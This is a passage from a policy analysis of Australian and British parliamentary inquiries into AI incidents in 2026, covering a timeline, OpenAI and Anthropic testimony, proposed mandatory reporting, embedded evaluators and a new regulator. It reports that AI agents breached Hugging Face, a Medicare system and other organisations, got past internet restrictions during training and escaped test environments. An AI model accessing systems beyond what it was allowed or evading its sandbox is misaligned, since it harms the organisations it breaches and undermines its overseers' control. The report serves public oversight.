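| 11–16 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face, which discloses the attack | |
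| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models breached three organisations during tests | |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in some training of its latest models | |
| 20 August | | Australia's opposition welcomes the new joint committee |
| 26 August | OpenAI and two outside groups report on the Hugging Face attack | |
| 9–10 September | OpenAI calls for mandatory national regulation, and emails Services Australia | Hawley opens his investigation in the same week |
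| 12 September | Anthropic commits to having outside evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI pledges to do the same | |
| 24–25 September | OpenAI pauses training and tool use for its most capable models | Albanese reveals the Medicare breach |
| 6 October | OpenAI and Anthropic give evidence in Sydney | The joint committee questions them |
| 12 October | | The committee sends early advice to Albanese |
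| 10 November | | The Australian government announces mandatory rules and a regulator |
| 18 November | | A British committee calls for an AI safety law |
| 23–24 November | | A minister tables the Medicare emails, and the joint committee's final report comes out |

OpenAI's August pause came before Hawley's investigation and before the Australian government knew about the Medicare breach. The second pause came days after an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions, and that incident is a more likely cause than a hearing that was still two weeks away.

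The change in how OpenAI reports breaches is harder to attribute. Kwon told the committee that an alarm now goes off if a model in training uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He credited this monitoring with catching a breach of a New South Wales government system the week before the hearing, which OpenAI reported to the state within 48 hours. In the Medicare case, the company had waited at least 29 days after finding the breach to report it. So OpenAI changed its practice between 10 September and the start of October, before members questioned Kwon.

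The committee may have hastened the change, because Kwon knew by late September that he would have to explain the delay in public. Albanese's announcement is at least as good an explanation, and Albanese had also told Altman directly of his "extreme concern".

### From a letter to a proposed law

Six days after the hearing, the committee wrote to Albanese with early advice. *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, lists the main security proposals. The committee wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. Companies that train models in Australia would have to give Australian security agencies early access to them. The committee also called for the government to review the protection of its own data immediately, and for a permanent parliamentary inquiry into AI.

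On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate much of this. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes the plan, under which any company that wants to operate frontier models in Australia would have to allow independent evaluation and report incidents rapidly. A new regulator could impose significant penalties. Because the duties would be a condition of operating in Australia, they would reach foreign companies better than a summons does. The government expects to legislate in 2027, but it published no draft bill, starting date or threshold for which models count.

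Ministers said that the plan matched the committee's letter, but the committee may have had less influence than this suggests. Albanese's government was already preparing AI laws for 2027 when the breach became public, although in March it was still relying on existing laws. Its own officials had also reviewed the breach, and the government accepted all 18 of their recommendations, including that ministers consider compulsory reporting with deadlines.

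The Prime Minister's office had also seen the committee's letter before Albanese received it. Senator David Pocock, an independent on the committee, complained that an adviser there had marked up a draft, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). The Australian Associated Press, which saw the markings, reported that the adviser had suggested changes and written "fine" beside some passages. Briskey and Duniam insisted that the committee was independent, and Briskey said that members had reached consensus on the letter. Their statements don't settle whether the adviser affected the text. If ministers can steer a committee's advice before they receive it, their acceptance of that advice is weak evidence of effective oversight.

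The final report, which Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* covered on 24 November, makes 46 recommendations. It came out two weeks after the government's plan, so it could not have caused the plan, but its detailed proposals are useful. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) explains that the committee wants evaluators to have "employee-like access" to a company's systems. Companies that train models abroad could meet the same requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes.

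The committee also wants to limit how regulators may use the reports that companies must make about possible unauthorised activity. If a company reported that its agent had got into a hospital's records, the regulator could not use the report itself to fine the company, but it could investigate separately and impose a fine based on what it found. Companies would have less reason to hide a breach, but a regulator may struggle to prove one that it knows about only from the company, as the Medicare case suggests.

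Piper Alderman notes that the government's plan did not address this protection, though government officials had recommended exploring something similar. The creation of a standing parliamentary committee on AI would be a clearer sign of the committee's influence, because the government's announced plan does not include one.

### Evidence the companies did not choose

In Sydney, the companies decided whom to send. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee also heard from former industry employees, who questioned the industry's safety culture, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. They described commercial pressure, and contracts and financial incentives that discourage staff from raising concerns. Developers told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but members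 found that each company sets its own safety threshold and decides for itself whether it has met it.

Former employees are the witnesses most likely to know what a company's executives would rather leave out, though their knowledge can be out of date and some may hold a grudge. Members also need no technical staff to understand a contract that punishes someone for speaking. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, refers to agents that had escaped test environments and accessed government systems. The committee identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to examine a model, and called for a bill in the next parliamentary session. It wants a regulator, separate from the AI Security Institute, that could pause dangerous training as well as block a release. Ministers should reply by about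 mid-January 2027.

In The Point's *AI Select Committee*, Darcie Newland, a policy officer at the Working with Women Alliance, argued that members of Australia's committee had let AI companies advertise at a hearing and had asked nothing about present harms, such as faked sexual images of real women. In one exchange that supports her first point, Andrew Hastie, an opposition member, asked Kwon for a 60-second "elevator pitch" on the benefits of AI, and Kwon talked about scientific breakthroughs and climate change. Her second point is fair about the hearing but less so about the final report, which covers labels on AI-generated content and chatbots that offer mental health support.

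### When companies ask for inspectors

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian committee that they would welcome compulsory incident reporting. OpenAI had already called for mandatory national regulation on 9 September, as Reuters reported. Three days later Amodei proposed in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for a law, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. A month later the Australian committee recommended placing independent experts inside companies, which Anthropic and OpenAI had already offered to do.

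OpenAI's offer may be sincere, since the Medicare breach gives it good reason to want its rivals to face the same reporting rules. Kwon also told members that a legal framework would set "clear expectations". But a company that volunteers for inspection can choose the inspectors, limit what they see and end the arrangement. Large companies can also afford compliance costs that smaller competitors can't, and may hope that an early offer will lead to a milder law.

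Legislators could remove some of these doubts by setting the evaluators' terms themselves. A bill could let the regulator choose the evaluators, allow them to report an incident without the company's permission, and stop the company from removing them. Counting how often evaluators reported a breach before the company did would then be an easy way to check how useful they are.
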